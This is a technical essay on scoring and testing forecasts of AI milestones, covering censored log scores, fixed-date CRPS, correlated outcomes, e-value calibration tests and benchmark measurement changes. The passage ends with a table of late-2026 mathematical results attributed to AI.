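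*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows that checking only the number of arrivals or only the adjusted PIT values is not enough. Over short windows, though, the number of arrivals does more to distinguish between forecasters. If a milestone arrives after 1.5 years and the evaluation date is at 3 years, Ana's adjusted PIT value is 0.59 and Ben's is 0.53, even though his mean wait is three times hers. Out of 20 milestones, she would expect 10.6 to arrive by the evaluation date and he would expect 4.4.

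Another approach keeps the unreached milestones in the histogram by spreading each one evenly between F(c) and 1, where its PIT value must eventually fall. This fills in the missing values by assuming that the forecast is right. Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018) warn in *Countdown Regression* that the method can make calibration look too good when most outcomes are censored.

### The censored log score

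The log score needs only a small change. The loss is

- −log f(y) if the milestone arrived after y years, with y ≤ c;
- −log(1 − F(c)) if it had not arrived by the evaluation date.

An unreached milestone is thus scored like a yes/no question with the answer "not yet". Ana gave a 47% chance that their milestone would not arrive by year 3, and Ben gave 78%. If it has not arrived by then, Ana loses 0.75 and Ben loses 0.25. Ben is ahead by only 0.50, because someone who gave an event a 47% chance should not lose much when it happens.

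*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) explains why this score is proper by censoring the forecast in the same way as the outcome, then scoring it as usual. Censoring turns every outcome after c into the single outcome "later than c". Censoring the forecast leaves its density unchanged up to c and assigns the remaining probability, 1 − F(c), to that single outcome. The ordinary log score of this censored forecast is the formula above. A forecaster who believes the distribution G must also believe that the censored outcome follows the censored version of G. An ordinary proper score therefore gives them the lowest expected loss when their censored report matches the censored version of G, as an honest report always does.

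Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove the same result by splitting the expected penalty for reporting F instead of G into two parts:

- the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts of whether the milestone arrives by c;
- G(c) times the divergence between the two distributions of its date, given that it arrives by c.

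Neither part can be negative. The first corresponds to the PIT check on the number of arrivals, and the second to the check on their timing. If Ben's distribution is right and the evaluation date is at 3 years, Ana's expected penalty is 0.199, of which 0.197 comes from the first part. Over such a short window, the censored log score is almost entirely a test of F(3).

The expected penalty would be 0.90 if the evaluator could wait for every milestone to arrive. Censoring removes most of that penalty, so the evaluator needs more independent milestones to tell Ana and Ben apart. With an evaluation date at 3 years, the number rises from 19 to 73 if Ana's distribution is right, and from 39 to 64 if Ben's is. The censored score corrects the bias but can't recover the information that later arrivals would have provided.

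Under the censored log score, changing the unit of time shifts the loss only for reached milestones, so the average loss is even harder to interpret by itself than under the ordinary log score. In *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) advise comparing models by rank rather than by the size of their scores. The censored log score separated good models from bad ones well in their simulations, but they recommend at least 50 to 100 cases.

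### CRPS up to the evaluation date

CRPS adds up Brier scores for every possible deadline. On the evaluation date, every earlier deadline has a known answer, whether or not the milestone has arrived, and the later ones can simply be left for another day. The fixed-date CRPS of Jonkers and colleagues therefore stops the sum at c:

- ∫₀^y F(s)² ds + ∫_y^c (1 − F(s))² ds if the milestone arrived after y years, with y ≤ c;
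- ∫₀^c F(s)² ds if it had not arrived by the evaluation date.

The same argument for honesty applies, but CRPS measures distances, so "later than c" must be given a position. Jonkers and colleagues place all the probability of dates after c at c. The censored forecast's cumulative probability then reaches 1 at c, as does the step function for the censored outcome, so nothing after c affects the score.

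For Ana and Ben, this gives the following losses if the evaluation date is at 3 years.

| Outcome by year 3 | Score | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reached | Censored log score | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Not reached | Fixed-date CRPS (years) | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Reached after 2 years | Censored log score | 1.89 | 2.65 |
| Reached after 2 years | Fixed-date CRPS (years) | 0.41 | 0.68 |

Ben's CRPS for a milestone reached after 2 years would be 4.32 if it covered all deadlines. Most of that comes from the probability he gave to waits of more than 3 years, and the fixed-date version leaves out the part of this penalty that falls after the evaluation date. Fixed-date scores from different windows are therefore not comparable, because a forecast scored over five years will usually have a larger loss than one scored over two.

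In medical studies, patients leave at different times, and researchers often don't know how long they would have followed a patient who died. Jonkers and colleagues therefore take a weighted average of the score over the possible follow-up times. They stress that the weights must not depend on the forecast being evaluated. In their simulations with four kinds of censoring, their scores always ranked the true distribution first out of five, while some scores that took their weights from each forecast ranked it last. Milestones with a common evaluation date don't need these weights, because the length of the window is known for all of them.

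### The dispute over Survival-CRPS

Survival-CRPS, an earlier version of CRPS for censored outcomes, differs from the fixed-date version only when the milestone has been reached. In that case, it continues the second integral to infinity instead of stopping at c.

Avati and colleagues introduced Survival-CRPS to train neural networks that predict when patients will die. They argued that the log score penalizes confident errors so heavily that models trained on it give very wide distributions, especially when most outcomes are censored. Only about 2.6% of the more than 3 million patients in one of their datasets had a recorded date of death. Models trained on Survival-CRPS gave sharper predictions and, by their measure, stayed calibrated. They described the score as a CRPS with weight only on the uncensored region, and concluded that it was proper.

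Rindt and colleagues showed that Survival-CRPS is not proper. The proof Avati and colleagues had in mind applies to a different formula, because giving weight only to the uncensored region would end the integral at c. For deadlines after c, Survival-CRPS penalizes forecasters who gave too low a probability to a milestone that has been reached, but it does not penalize those who gave too high a probability to one that is still unreached. This is the same bias that comes from scoring only reached milestones, but it affects only deadlines after c.

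This gives forecasters a strong incentive to forecast early dates. Suppose Ben believes his own distribution and the evaluation date is at 3 years. His expected Survival-CRPS is 1.10 if he reports honestly and 0.51 if he reports Ana's forecast. If he keeps his own forecast for the first three years and moves all the remaining probability to just after the evaluation date, his expected loss falls to 0.29. Under the fixed-date CRPS, his expected loss is 0.29 if he reports honestly and 0.42 if he reports Ana's forecast.

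Rindt and colleagues tested the Survival-CRPS on a million simulated outcomes with a true mean close to 100 and censoring after 10 on average. Lower scores are better, but the true distribution scored 3.88 and a false one with a mean of 25 scored 1.65. The censored log score ranked them correctly, with 0.51 for the true distribution and 0.63 for the false one.

Zobolas and colleagues reviewed the dispute and constructed their own counterexample, which supports Rindt and colleagues, so the mathematical question seems settled. The flaw may also explain some of the sharpness that Avati and colleagues reported, because a score that rewards moving probability from late dates to earlier ones tends to produce narrower distributions. Avati and colleagues' complaint about the log score's sensitivity is still valid, but the fixed-date CRPS addresses it without the bias.

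### The same formula for large losses

Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011) used the censored log score in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails* to compare forecasts of large financial losses. Scoring only the days with large losses favors fat-tailed forecasts, so they censored the returns on all other days. If r is the threshold for a large loss, a return y at or below r has a penalty of −log f(y), and any other return has a penalty of −log(1 − F(r)). Replacing the return with a waiting time and r with the evaluation date gives the score for milestones. An unreached milestone is censored because its date is not yet known, whereas the censored returns are known and deliberately ignored.

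Diks and colleagues also considered a conditional score, −log(f(y)/F(r)), which uses only the large losses and rescales each forecast's tail to a total probability of 1. Like dividing PIT values by F(c), this ignores how much probability each forecast gives to large losses overall, so forecasts with similar tail shapes get similar scores even if one makes large losses ten times as likely. In their simulations, tests based on the censored score were generally better at detecting a wrong forecast.

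They then compared two forecasts of daily S&P 500 returns over 5,115 days up to March 2008. Both used the same volatility model, but one had a Student t distribution and the other a Laplace distribution, which usually had the fatter tails. For roughly the worst 5% of returns, the uncorrected log score favoured Laplace with a Diebold–Mariano ratio of 4.8, which would normally be overwhelming evidence. The conditional and censored scores favoured Student t, with ratios of 2.3 and 1.5. In a separate check that also supported Student t, returns fell below its forecast 1% quantile on 1.04% of days, against 0.55% for Laplace. The uncorrected score had therefore probably favoured the wrong forecast, despite the high ratio. An evaluator who scores only reached milestones risks the same mistake, favouring forecasts that expect milestones too soon just as the uncorrected score favoured fatter tails.

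de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, extended the method to any strictly proper score and any region of interest. The fixed-date CRPS is also a case of the threshold-weighted CRPS that they attribute to Gneiting and Ranjan, with full weight before the threshold and none after it. They prove that, when the evaluation concerns only one region, the most powerful test between two specified forecasts uses the ratio of their censored likelihoods. For milestones, this is a test on the difference in censored log scores.

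They also give a reason to censor even when all the outcomes are known. In their example, Jim wins a car if he draws a silver ball from a vase with one silver, two orange and three blue balls. He thinks the vase holds one silver, four orange and one blue, while Pam thinks it holds two, one and three. Pam's forecast is closer to the truth overall, but Jim's is exactly right about the chance of winning. Censoring merges orange and blue into "not silver", which puts Jim first. Similarly, a government that needs to know only whether a milestone will arrive before 2030 could censor all later dates, so that a forecaster's opinions about the 2040s would not affect the comparison.

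### After the evaluation date, and "never"

Two forecasts that agree up to the evaluation date get the same score, however much they disagree afterwards. Suppose a third forecaster matched Ana's distribution for the first three years but said that a milestone still unreached by then would never arrive. Ana put her remaining 47% on later dates, with a mean further wait of 4 years. Their scores would be identical, however many similar milestones we scored after three years. Jonkers and colleagues make the same point about patients, since researchers with two years of follow-up can check a five-year survival forecast only by extrapolating. A good three-year record is still some evidence, though indirect, that a forecaster's judgement about later years can be trusted.

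Censoring also resolves most of the difficulty with "never". The ordinary CRPS is infinite for any forecast with some probability on "never", but the fixed-date version is finite because it stops at c. The censored log score includes "never" in 1 − F(c), together with all dates after c. Metaculus similarly scores outcomes beyond the end of a question's range like a yes/no question on the total probability outside the range. Its forecasters don't have to say how much of that probability belongs to "never".

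Suppose Ana had put 20% on "never" and spread the other 80% as before. If the milestone is unreached after 3 years, her log loss is 0.55 instead of 0.75. If it arrives at 3 years, her log loss is 2.36 instead of 2.14. The 20% helps more the longer the milestone remains unreached. After 20 years without an arrival, her log loss would be 1.58 instead of 5.00. But putting the same 20% on the 22nd century would have helped just as much, and an evaluator can't confirm at any date that a milestone will never arrive.

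Zobolas and colleagues found one case in which assigning probability to the event never happening makes the censored log score improper. This case requires both that the event might never happen and that the follow-up might never end, so a fixed evaluation date rules it out.

### Choosing the evaluation date

The argument for both scores assumes that forecasters could learn nothing new from the evaluation date about when the milestones arrive. This is true of a date set in advance, such as the end of 2028, but not of one chosen because a milestone has just been reached.

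A milestone's arrival can immediately reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Until the milestone arrives, Ben's lead over Ana on the censored log score grows by 1/6 each year, reaching 0.50 after three years. If it then arrives, Ana gains 1.10 on him and leads by 0.60. Whoever decides when to publish the scores could therefore favor Ben by publishing just before the arrival or Ana by publishing just after it.

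Another problem arises when people review forecasts only if the milestone is reached. If it is reached within three years, Ana gets the better log score even if Ben's distribution is right. If it isn't, Ben's forecast would have scored better, but nobody compares the two. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the resulting incentive to exaggerate the chance of a dramatic event, since the forecaster gets credit if it happens and isn't evaluated if it doesn't. Reviews of AI forecasts that cover only resolved date questions can have the same bias.

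Fixed-date CRPS also has a weakness in the opposite direction. If the evaluation date is the day the milestone arrives, c equals y and the second integral disappears, so the score is the same as if the milestone were still unreached. If evaluators always scored milestones on the day they arrived, the best forecast would be "never". With an arrival after 3 years, Ana would lose 0.33 and Ben 0.05, although the full CRPS is 0.78 for her and 3.69 for him.

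The log score works better, since the loss for a reached milestone doesn't depend on the evaluation date. If the milestones were independent and an evaluator had committed to scoring all of them at the next arrival, however long it took, forecasters would still get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. But AI milestones tend to arrive together. If one arrival often comes just before several others, scoring on that day will record the others as unreached shortly before they arrive, and favour forecasters who expected them to take much longer.

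Evaluators starting a new project can avoid these problems by listing the milestones and fixing several evaluation dates before any outcomes are known. Publishing the scores for every date prevents anyone from picking the most convenient one, though the scores are not independent evidence because they concern the same milestones. For old forecasts, it is too late to fix the dates in advance, so it is reasonable to score each forecast a round number of years after it was made, as long as the evaluator also shows whether the ranking changes when the evaluation date is a year earlier or later.

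## What a few related outcomes can show

For independent milestones, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects calibration at the 5% level if the share of PIT values below some point differs from the expected share by more than a critical distance. Facchinetti (2009), in *A Procedure to Find Exact Critical Values of Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test*, calculated this distance as 0.56 for five outcomes, 0.41 for ten and 0.29 for twenty. With five outcomes, the test rejects forecasts as too late only if all five PIT values are below 0.44, at least four are below 0.24 or at least three are below 0.04.

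The table gives the test's chance of rejecting forecasts with various errors. The long-run gap is the gap that would remain with unlimited outcomes. The last three rows assume bell curves.

| Forecasts | Long-run gap | Chance of rejection, 5 outcomes | Chance of rejection, 10 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| Mean wait three times too long (Ben's, if Ana's are right) | 0.38 | 46% | 81% |
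| One standard deviation too late | 0.38 | 48% | 77% |
| Half the right width | 0.16 | 19% | 25% |
| Twice the right width | 0.16 | 1.5% | 5% |

Ten independent milestones would therefore usually be enough to detect a large bias, but not an error in width. With five outcomes, forecasts twice as wide as they should be pass more often than calibrated ones. Folding the PIT values around 0.5, as Valentin does, raises the chance of detecting forecasts that are half the right width from 19% to 35% with five outcomes, and from 25% to 57% with ten.

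Massey's *The Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test for Goodness of Fit* (1951) shows that, for larger samples, (1.36/gap)² outcomes guarantee at least a 50% chance of detecting the gap. A long-run gap of 0.2 requires 47 outcomes, and the gap of 0.16 in the last two rows requires about 71. Testing forecasts against a stricter standard than uniform PIT values can require far more. In *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015), Strähl and Ziegel simulated a test of whether a forecaster's probabilities for yes/no events stay accurate whatever a rival predicts. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities passed 11% of the time with 10,000 outcomes and 85% of the time with a million.

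### Odds between two forecasters

A few outcomes are more informative when the question is which of two forecasts is closer to the truth. Ana's log score minus Ben's is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the density she gave the outcome divided by the density he gave it. Adding these differences over several independent milestones multiplies the ratios. Someone who believed beforehand that one of the two forecasts was right, and that each was equally likely to be, should afterwards hold odds in favor of Ana's forecast equal to the product.

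If Ana's distribution is right, each independent milestone adds an average of 0.43 to the log odds in her favour. To reach odds of 20 to 1, she needs a total of ln 20, or 3.0, which should take about 3.0/0.43 = 7 milestones. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) derives this rule, the logarithm of the target odds divided by the mean gain, as an approximation. The true average is nearer 8, because the last milestone usually takes the odds past 20. After seven milestones, Ana would have odds of at least 20 to 1 about 56% of the time, and Ben would still be ahead 6% of the time.

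If Ben's distribution is right, he gains 0.90 per milestone on average, and the rule gives an estimate of between three and four milestones. He actually needs 5.5 on average, because most of his gain comes from occasional very late arrivals, which far overshoot the target. A single milestone still unreached after 18 years would be enough for him. Ana can never gain more than a factor of three from one milestone, so she needs at least three, however early they arrive.

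If Ana was right, the Diebold–Mariano test needed 19 milestones for an 80% chance of telling the same two forecasters apart. Unlike the odds, the test allows for both forecasts being wrong. If the true mean wait were 5 years, Ana's forecast of 4 would be wrong, but the total would still grow by 0.27 per milestone in her favour. High odds against Ben therefore show only that her forecast is closer to the truth than his on the log score.

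Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, uses the same odds and stops as soon as they are decisive. *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection* (Frazier and Poskitt, 2025) extends the test to other scores, so an evaluator who scores forecasts by how many years they miss by could also stop early.

### When milestones arrive together

One speed-up in AI research can bring many milestones forward at once. Suppose that n outcomes each have variance s² and that every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is then

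s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n,

whereas n independent outcomes would give s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of outcomes,

n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009) credits this formula to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which used it for experts whose errors are correlated. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, however large n becomes.

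| Correlation r | 5 milestones | 20 milestones | 100 milestones | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Ana's lead over Ben on one milestone is ln 3 − y/6. This is a linear function of the wait y, so two leads have the same correlation, r, as the two waits. If r is 0.1, 21 milestones provide as much information about her average lead as seven independent ones. If r is 0.3, no number of milestones provides that much.

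When outcomes are related, chance results can also look like strong evidence of miscalibration. Suppose that four milestones all have PIT values below 0.1. For a calibrated forecaster, the probability of this is 0.0001 if the milestones are independent and 0.1 if they always share the same PIT value. If the PIT values are converted to values from a normal distribution, and each pair of these has a correlation of 0.3, the probability is about 0.003, which is still small but nearly thirty times the probability for independent milestones.

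Correlation between outcomes affects comparisons between forecasters at least as much. With 20 milestones and r = 0.3, an evaluator who assumed independence would find a significant difference between two equally good forecasters about half the time instead of 5% of the time. The evaluator could not detect this problem from the data, because a common shift moves all 20 score differences in the same direction without increasing their spread.

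Estimating r is hard for the same reason. Benchmark scores suggest r might be large. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study of 591 language models on twelve tests in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. There are exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of general knowledge, though it had data on far fewer models.

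These figures describe differences between models rather than the shared surprises that r describes. A forecaster who already expected AI to improve at everything is surprised only when the overall pace is faster or slower than expected, so r could be well below 0.73. The 0.3 used here is an assumption for illustration.

Choosing milestones from different fields helps somewhat. If milestones within a field have a correlation of 0.5 and those in different fields have 0.1, then 20 milestones from one field count as 1.9 independent ones, while five from each of four fields count as 4.4. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of how well AI systems forecast, treats questions as independent in its significance tests. It warns that this may overstate confidence, but says the concern is somewhat reduced because its questions come from many domains. A list of AI milestones can't be nearly as varied.

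### More forecasters, more updates and more thresholds

Adding forecasters doesn't add outcomes, and it improves a combined forecast less than their number suggests. Broomell and Budescu report correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. At a correlation of 0.8, ten experts provide as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) found it surprising that an extra correlated expert adds so little, and explained why in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* AI forecasters are no more diverse. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different models, which makes three models equivalent to 1.2 independent ones by the same calculation (the paper gives 1.3).

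Dividing one wait into daily outcomes adds no evidence. If Ana and Ben's milestone arrives after 3 years, the evaluator could ask every morning whether it would arrive that day, and collect about 1,100 answers. But the daily log-score differences add up to 0.60, exactly Ana's lead on the original forecast.

A series of thresholds on one benchmark has a similar flaw. Todd badly underestimated progress on FrontierMath. If Todd had given a separate date for each score of 40%, 50% and so on up to 90%, all six dates would have been too late for the same reason. A new model can also pass several thresholds on the day of its release. If neighbouring thresholds have a correlation of 0.9, ten of them provide as much evidence as 1.1 independent milestones. The extra thresholds do show the shape of a forecast in more detail, which may be reason enough to ask for them.

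### Short questions, asked repeatedly

To get more outcomes, an evaluator needs more separate stretches of time, and can get them by asking level questions about the near future. Every three months, forecasters predict what the best score on each of several benchmarks will be at the end of the next quarter. Every question is resolved on schedule, so no outcome is censored.

Suppose there are ten benchmarks, surprises within a quarter have a correlation of 0.5, and surprises in different quarters are independent. Each quarter is then worth 1.8 independent outcomes, and two years of questions are worth 14.5. Doubling the number of benchmarks would raise the total only to 15.2, but doubling the number of quarters would raise it to 29.

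The assumption that quarters are unrelated is reasonable for testing calibration. If a forecaster sees each result before making the next forecast, their PIT values should be unrelated from one quarter to the next, as in Diebold and colleagues' theorem for returns. The assumption is less reasonable for comparing two forecasters, since one may do better throughout a long boom.

AI systems also eventually approach the maximum score on a benchmark, and an evaluator who replaces it must choose the new one before seeing how fast AI improves on it. A larger concern is that skill at predicting the next quarter may not carry over to the next decade. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, lists as an open question whether to validate forecasts on near-term progress or on historical data.

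### Forecasting the common factor

A forecaster could also state how milestones are related. Suppose two forecasters each give each of four milestones a 10% chance of arriving by a deadline. One treats the milestones as independent. The other gives a 10% chance to a general speed-up, in which each milestone has a 73% chance of arriving, and otherwise gives each a 3% chance. Scoring the milestones separately always produces a tie, because both forecasters gave each one the same 10%. Scoring the joint forecast, which is the probability each forecaster gave to the whole pattern of arrivals, gives them different scores.

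| What happens by the deadline | Log loss, independent forecast | Log loss, forecast with a common factor |
|---|---|---|
| None arrives | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Only the first arrives | 2.62 | 3.65 |
| All four arrive | 9.21 | 3.56 |

The forecaster who allowed for a speed-up scores much better if all four milestones arrive and slightly better if none does, but the other scores better if just one arrives. The log score handles the dependence between milestones correctly without an estimate of r, because the forecasters have already supplied their own views of that dependence.

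The common factor can be a quantity rather than a yes/no event. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a single scale of general capability and finds that the scale predicts benchmark scores well, though some models are stronger in one domain than another. A forecaster could give a distribution for the best model's place on such a scale in each future year, and then a distribution for each milestone at a given place on the scale. Once the general pace is known, an evaluator can check the milestone forecasts against 20 milestones whose remaining errors should be much less correlated. The forecast of the pace itself still has only one outcome per period, and the pace is probably the more important part for someone who wants to know when powerful AI will arrive.

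### Backtests and hindsight

Analysts of returns and inflation get many of their outcomes from backtests, in which a model forecasts a past period using only earlier data. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, fitted models to US data from 1960 to early 1986, then moved forward a month at a time, refitting the models at each step. This gave them 470 one-month-ahead forecasts without waiting 39 years. A formula that predicts benchmark scores from computing power could be backtested in the same way, but human forecasters could not, because they know what has happened since.

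Frazier and Poskitt describe a trade-off in any backtest. Data used to fit the model can't also be used to test it, so a longer fitting period leaves fewer outcomes to test it on, and the usual tests are valid only when there are many. AI researchers have only a short history to divide between fitting and testing, and many benchmarks cover just a few years.

Removing hindsight from a backtest is harder than removing later data. One of the models in Grob and colleagues' backtest is a distributional random forest, a method published in 2022, so no one could have used it in 1986. Someone who builds a model of AI progress in 2026 already knows that progress was fast, that more computing power helped and which benchmarks people still care about. That knowledge influences their choice of formula even if they fit it only to data up to 2020. A language model asked to forecast from an earlier date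 has the same advantage if its training text describes what happened later.

An evaluator can limit the problem by testing several plausible formulas, including ones that failed, and by freezing the code before new results come in. From then on, the model makes real forecasts, and the evaluator has to wait for outcomes to accumulate. Backtests also don't remove the dependence between milestones, because all past milestones come from one history.

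### Betting against calibration

Because outcomes arrive slowly, evaluators will want to test the forecasts again after each one. An ordinary 5% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm only if it is run once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Repeating it after every outcome raises that chance. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, avoid this problem by using e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, so large values are evidence against the hypothesis.

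One way to understand the test is as a series of bets against the forecaster, starting with a stake of 1.

1. Before the next outcome, choose a betting function b(u) on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has an area of 1. It should be high where the next PIT value seems likely to fall if the forecasts are miscalibrated.
2. When the outcome arrives, compute its PIT value u and multiply the stake by b(u). If the forecasts are calibrated, u is uniform and the average multiplier is the area under b, which is 1. The bet is fair.
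3. Repeat for each new outcome, changing b if earlier PIT values suggest a better bet.
4. Reject calibration at the 5% level if the stake ever reaches 20.

The last step works because nobody can expect to profit from fair bets. If the stake had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, a bettor who stopped at that point would finish with more than 1 on average. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, no matter how often the evaluator looks. This result is Ville's inequality.

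For example, someone who suspects that forecasts are too late could use b(u) = 2(1 − u), which multiplies the stake by up to 2 when the PIT value is low. If the first six values are 0.05, 0.12, 0.08, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.07, the stake grows to 1.9, 3.3, 6.2, 9.8, 17.7 and 33, and the test rejects at the sixth. The bolder function 3(1 − u)² would take the stake to 31 after four. When this bolder bet is made against Ben's forecasts, it equals the likelihood ratio in Ana's favour, because 3(1 − u)² is the density of his PIT values when her distribution is right. The earlier odds of 20 to 1 therefore also give a valid 5% test of Ben's forecasts, and an evaluator may check them after every milestone. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that likelihood ratios used this way amount to Wald's test without a rule for accepting the hypothesis.

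This freedom makes the test slower to reject. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would have rejected after the first three values, with a gap of 0.88 against a critical distance of 0.71, provided the evaluator had committed to stopping at three.

Arnold and colleagues usually choose the bet by fitting a flexible curve, the beta distribution, to the earlier PIT values. The first fits are unreliable, so they set the first ten multipliers to 1. With ten milestones or fewer, this version of the test can't produce evidence, so the evaluator has to fix a bet in advance. In their simulations with 360 outcomes, the fitted bets were better than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at detecting wrong widths and worse at detecting bias.

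The path of the stake can reveal errors that a final histogram does not show. In Arnold and colleagues' study of German weather stations, the PIT histogram for wind forecasts at Schwerin looked almost flat. But the stake had passed 10 million at the end of 2011, then fallen close to zero when the bias changed direction and the old bets began to lose. The earlier peak is still a valid reason for rejecting calibration. Grob and colleagues also found that calibration failed in episodes. Some of their models were far too confident about US inflation during the global financial crisis and about euro-area inflation after the pandemic. AI milestone forecasts that were too late in one period and too early in the next could also pass an ordinary calibration test on the whole record.

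Tests of overlapping forecasts need a higher threshold. For forecasts h periods ahead, Arnold and colleagues split the outcomes into h series without overlaps, bet on each separately and average the highest stakes reached. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, that average has to reach 20 × e × ln h instead of 20. For quarterly forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead, h is 4 and the threshold is about 75. For forecasts of the next quarter's scores, it stays at 20.

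The test still requires each PIT value to be uniform given the earlier results. Milestones forecast on the same day fail this condition, because a few early arrivals make further early arrivals more likely. If four milestones always had the same PIT value u, multiplying their four bet multipliers of 2(1 − u) would turn a stake of 1 into 3.2 on average, even if the forecaster were perfectly calibrated. Averaging the multipliers instead gives a valid e-value under any dependence, but the average cannot exceed 2.

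A joint distribution for all the milestones includes the correlations between them. If Ana and Ben each gave one, the evaluator could compare the likelihoods of everything observed so far under the two forecasts, including the fact that some milestones had not yet been reached. If Ben's distribution is right, the likelihood ratio in Ana's favour has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 to 1, even if she chooses when to publish it. Old forecasts that dated each milestone separately lack these correlations, so the evaluator has to supply them and should show how the ratio changes under different assumptions.

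## Deciding whether and when a milestone was reached

All the scores and tests described so far take the milestone's date as given. For financial returns, an exchange publishes a closing price every trading day, and anyone who computes the return from it gets the same number. The date of a milestone depends on a written criterion, a test and a judge, and changing any of them can move the date by months or years. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI experts in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They add that people who use the same definition still disagree substantially.

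### When the measure changes

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a measure called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public evidence behind forecasts of AI progress up to 12 August 2026. The audit covers 62 AI systems, which Costa selected and doesn't present as a complete list. Of the 71 quantitative findings, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. The findings had 16 sources, but were as concentrated as if they had come from fewer than two sources of equal size. If METR's tasks happen to suit some kinds of model, all 52 findings could share the same error.

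Costa also compared versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the time horizon, using seven systems that METR had measured on both. On logarithmic scales, the slope of the new version against the old was 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor. At 1.21, a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so the same models seem to improve about a fifth faster.

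The choice of version affects how well a forecast of when AI will pass a threshold appears to have done. Suppose the two versions agree at one hour, horizons on the old version double every four months, and a forecaster predicted when AI would reach 40 hours. When the new version gives 40 hours, the old one gives 21, so the milestone arrives 3.6 months earlier on the new version. If the forecast was a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 months, centred on the date when AI reaches 40 hours on the old version, its PIT value is 0.50 on the old version and 0.11 on the new one. The ends of the confidence interval give shifts of two weeks and six months.

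The dates shift more for higher thresholds, by five months at 167 hours (about a month of work). An evaluator tracking several thresholds on this measure would see all of them reached early, and could mistake the effect of a version change for forecaster bias.

In November 2026, METR moved to harder tasks. Evaluators need harder tasks once models complete most of the old ones, because few of the rest are long enough to show at what length the success rate falls to half. But someone who had already forecast the date of a 100-hour horizon may not have specified which tasks would count. The evaluator could keep the old tasks, although they may no longer measure such long horizons well. Switching to the new ones without adjustment could move the date by an unknown amount.

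Testing the same models on both sets of tasks would give only a rough estimate of the shift unless there were many models. Costa calculates that with seven models, a slope must differ from 1 by about 25% to be detected reliably, and that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models. The slope also depends on the choice of scale. For six models that had taken both a general-knowledge test called MMLU and its harder successor, the slope was 0.98 on one common scale for percentages and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale.

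### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven unsolved problems, called the Millennium Prize Problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked a panel of experts, known as LEAP, how likely it was that AI would solve one of these problems, or help substantially with a solution, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median forecasts were 10%, 20% and 60%. For 2040, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 30% to 81%.

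The answer is yes if there are credible reports by the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped them substantially. In the second case, most members of a panel of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that it probably couldn't have been produced without AI. If there are no such reports, the answer is no.

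Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster and a co-author of the paper, took "solved" to mean that the Clay Mathematics Institute had accepted the solution. The institute considers a solution only after it has appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he therefore gave only 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Murphy and colleagues report that many other panellists with low forecasts cited the two-year rule, so those forecasts may reflect the Clay Institute's procedures more than the panellists' expectations of AI.

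In late 2026, several events could each have counted as the milestone.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| OpenAI announces an AI-found solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow | 8 September 2026 |
| Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, releases a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model, Claude | 20 November 2026 |
| Two organisations behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, endorse the Riemann proof | 21 November 2026 |
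| The Clay Institute acknowledges the Riemann proof | 4 December 2026 |
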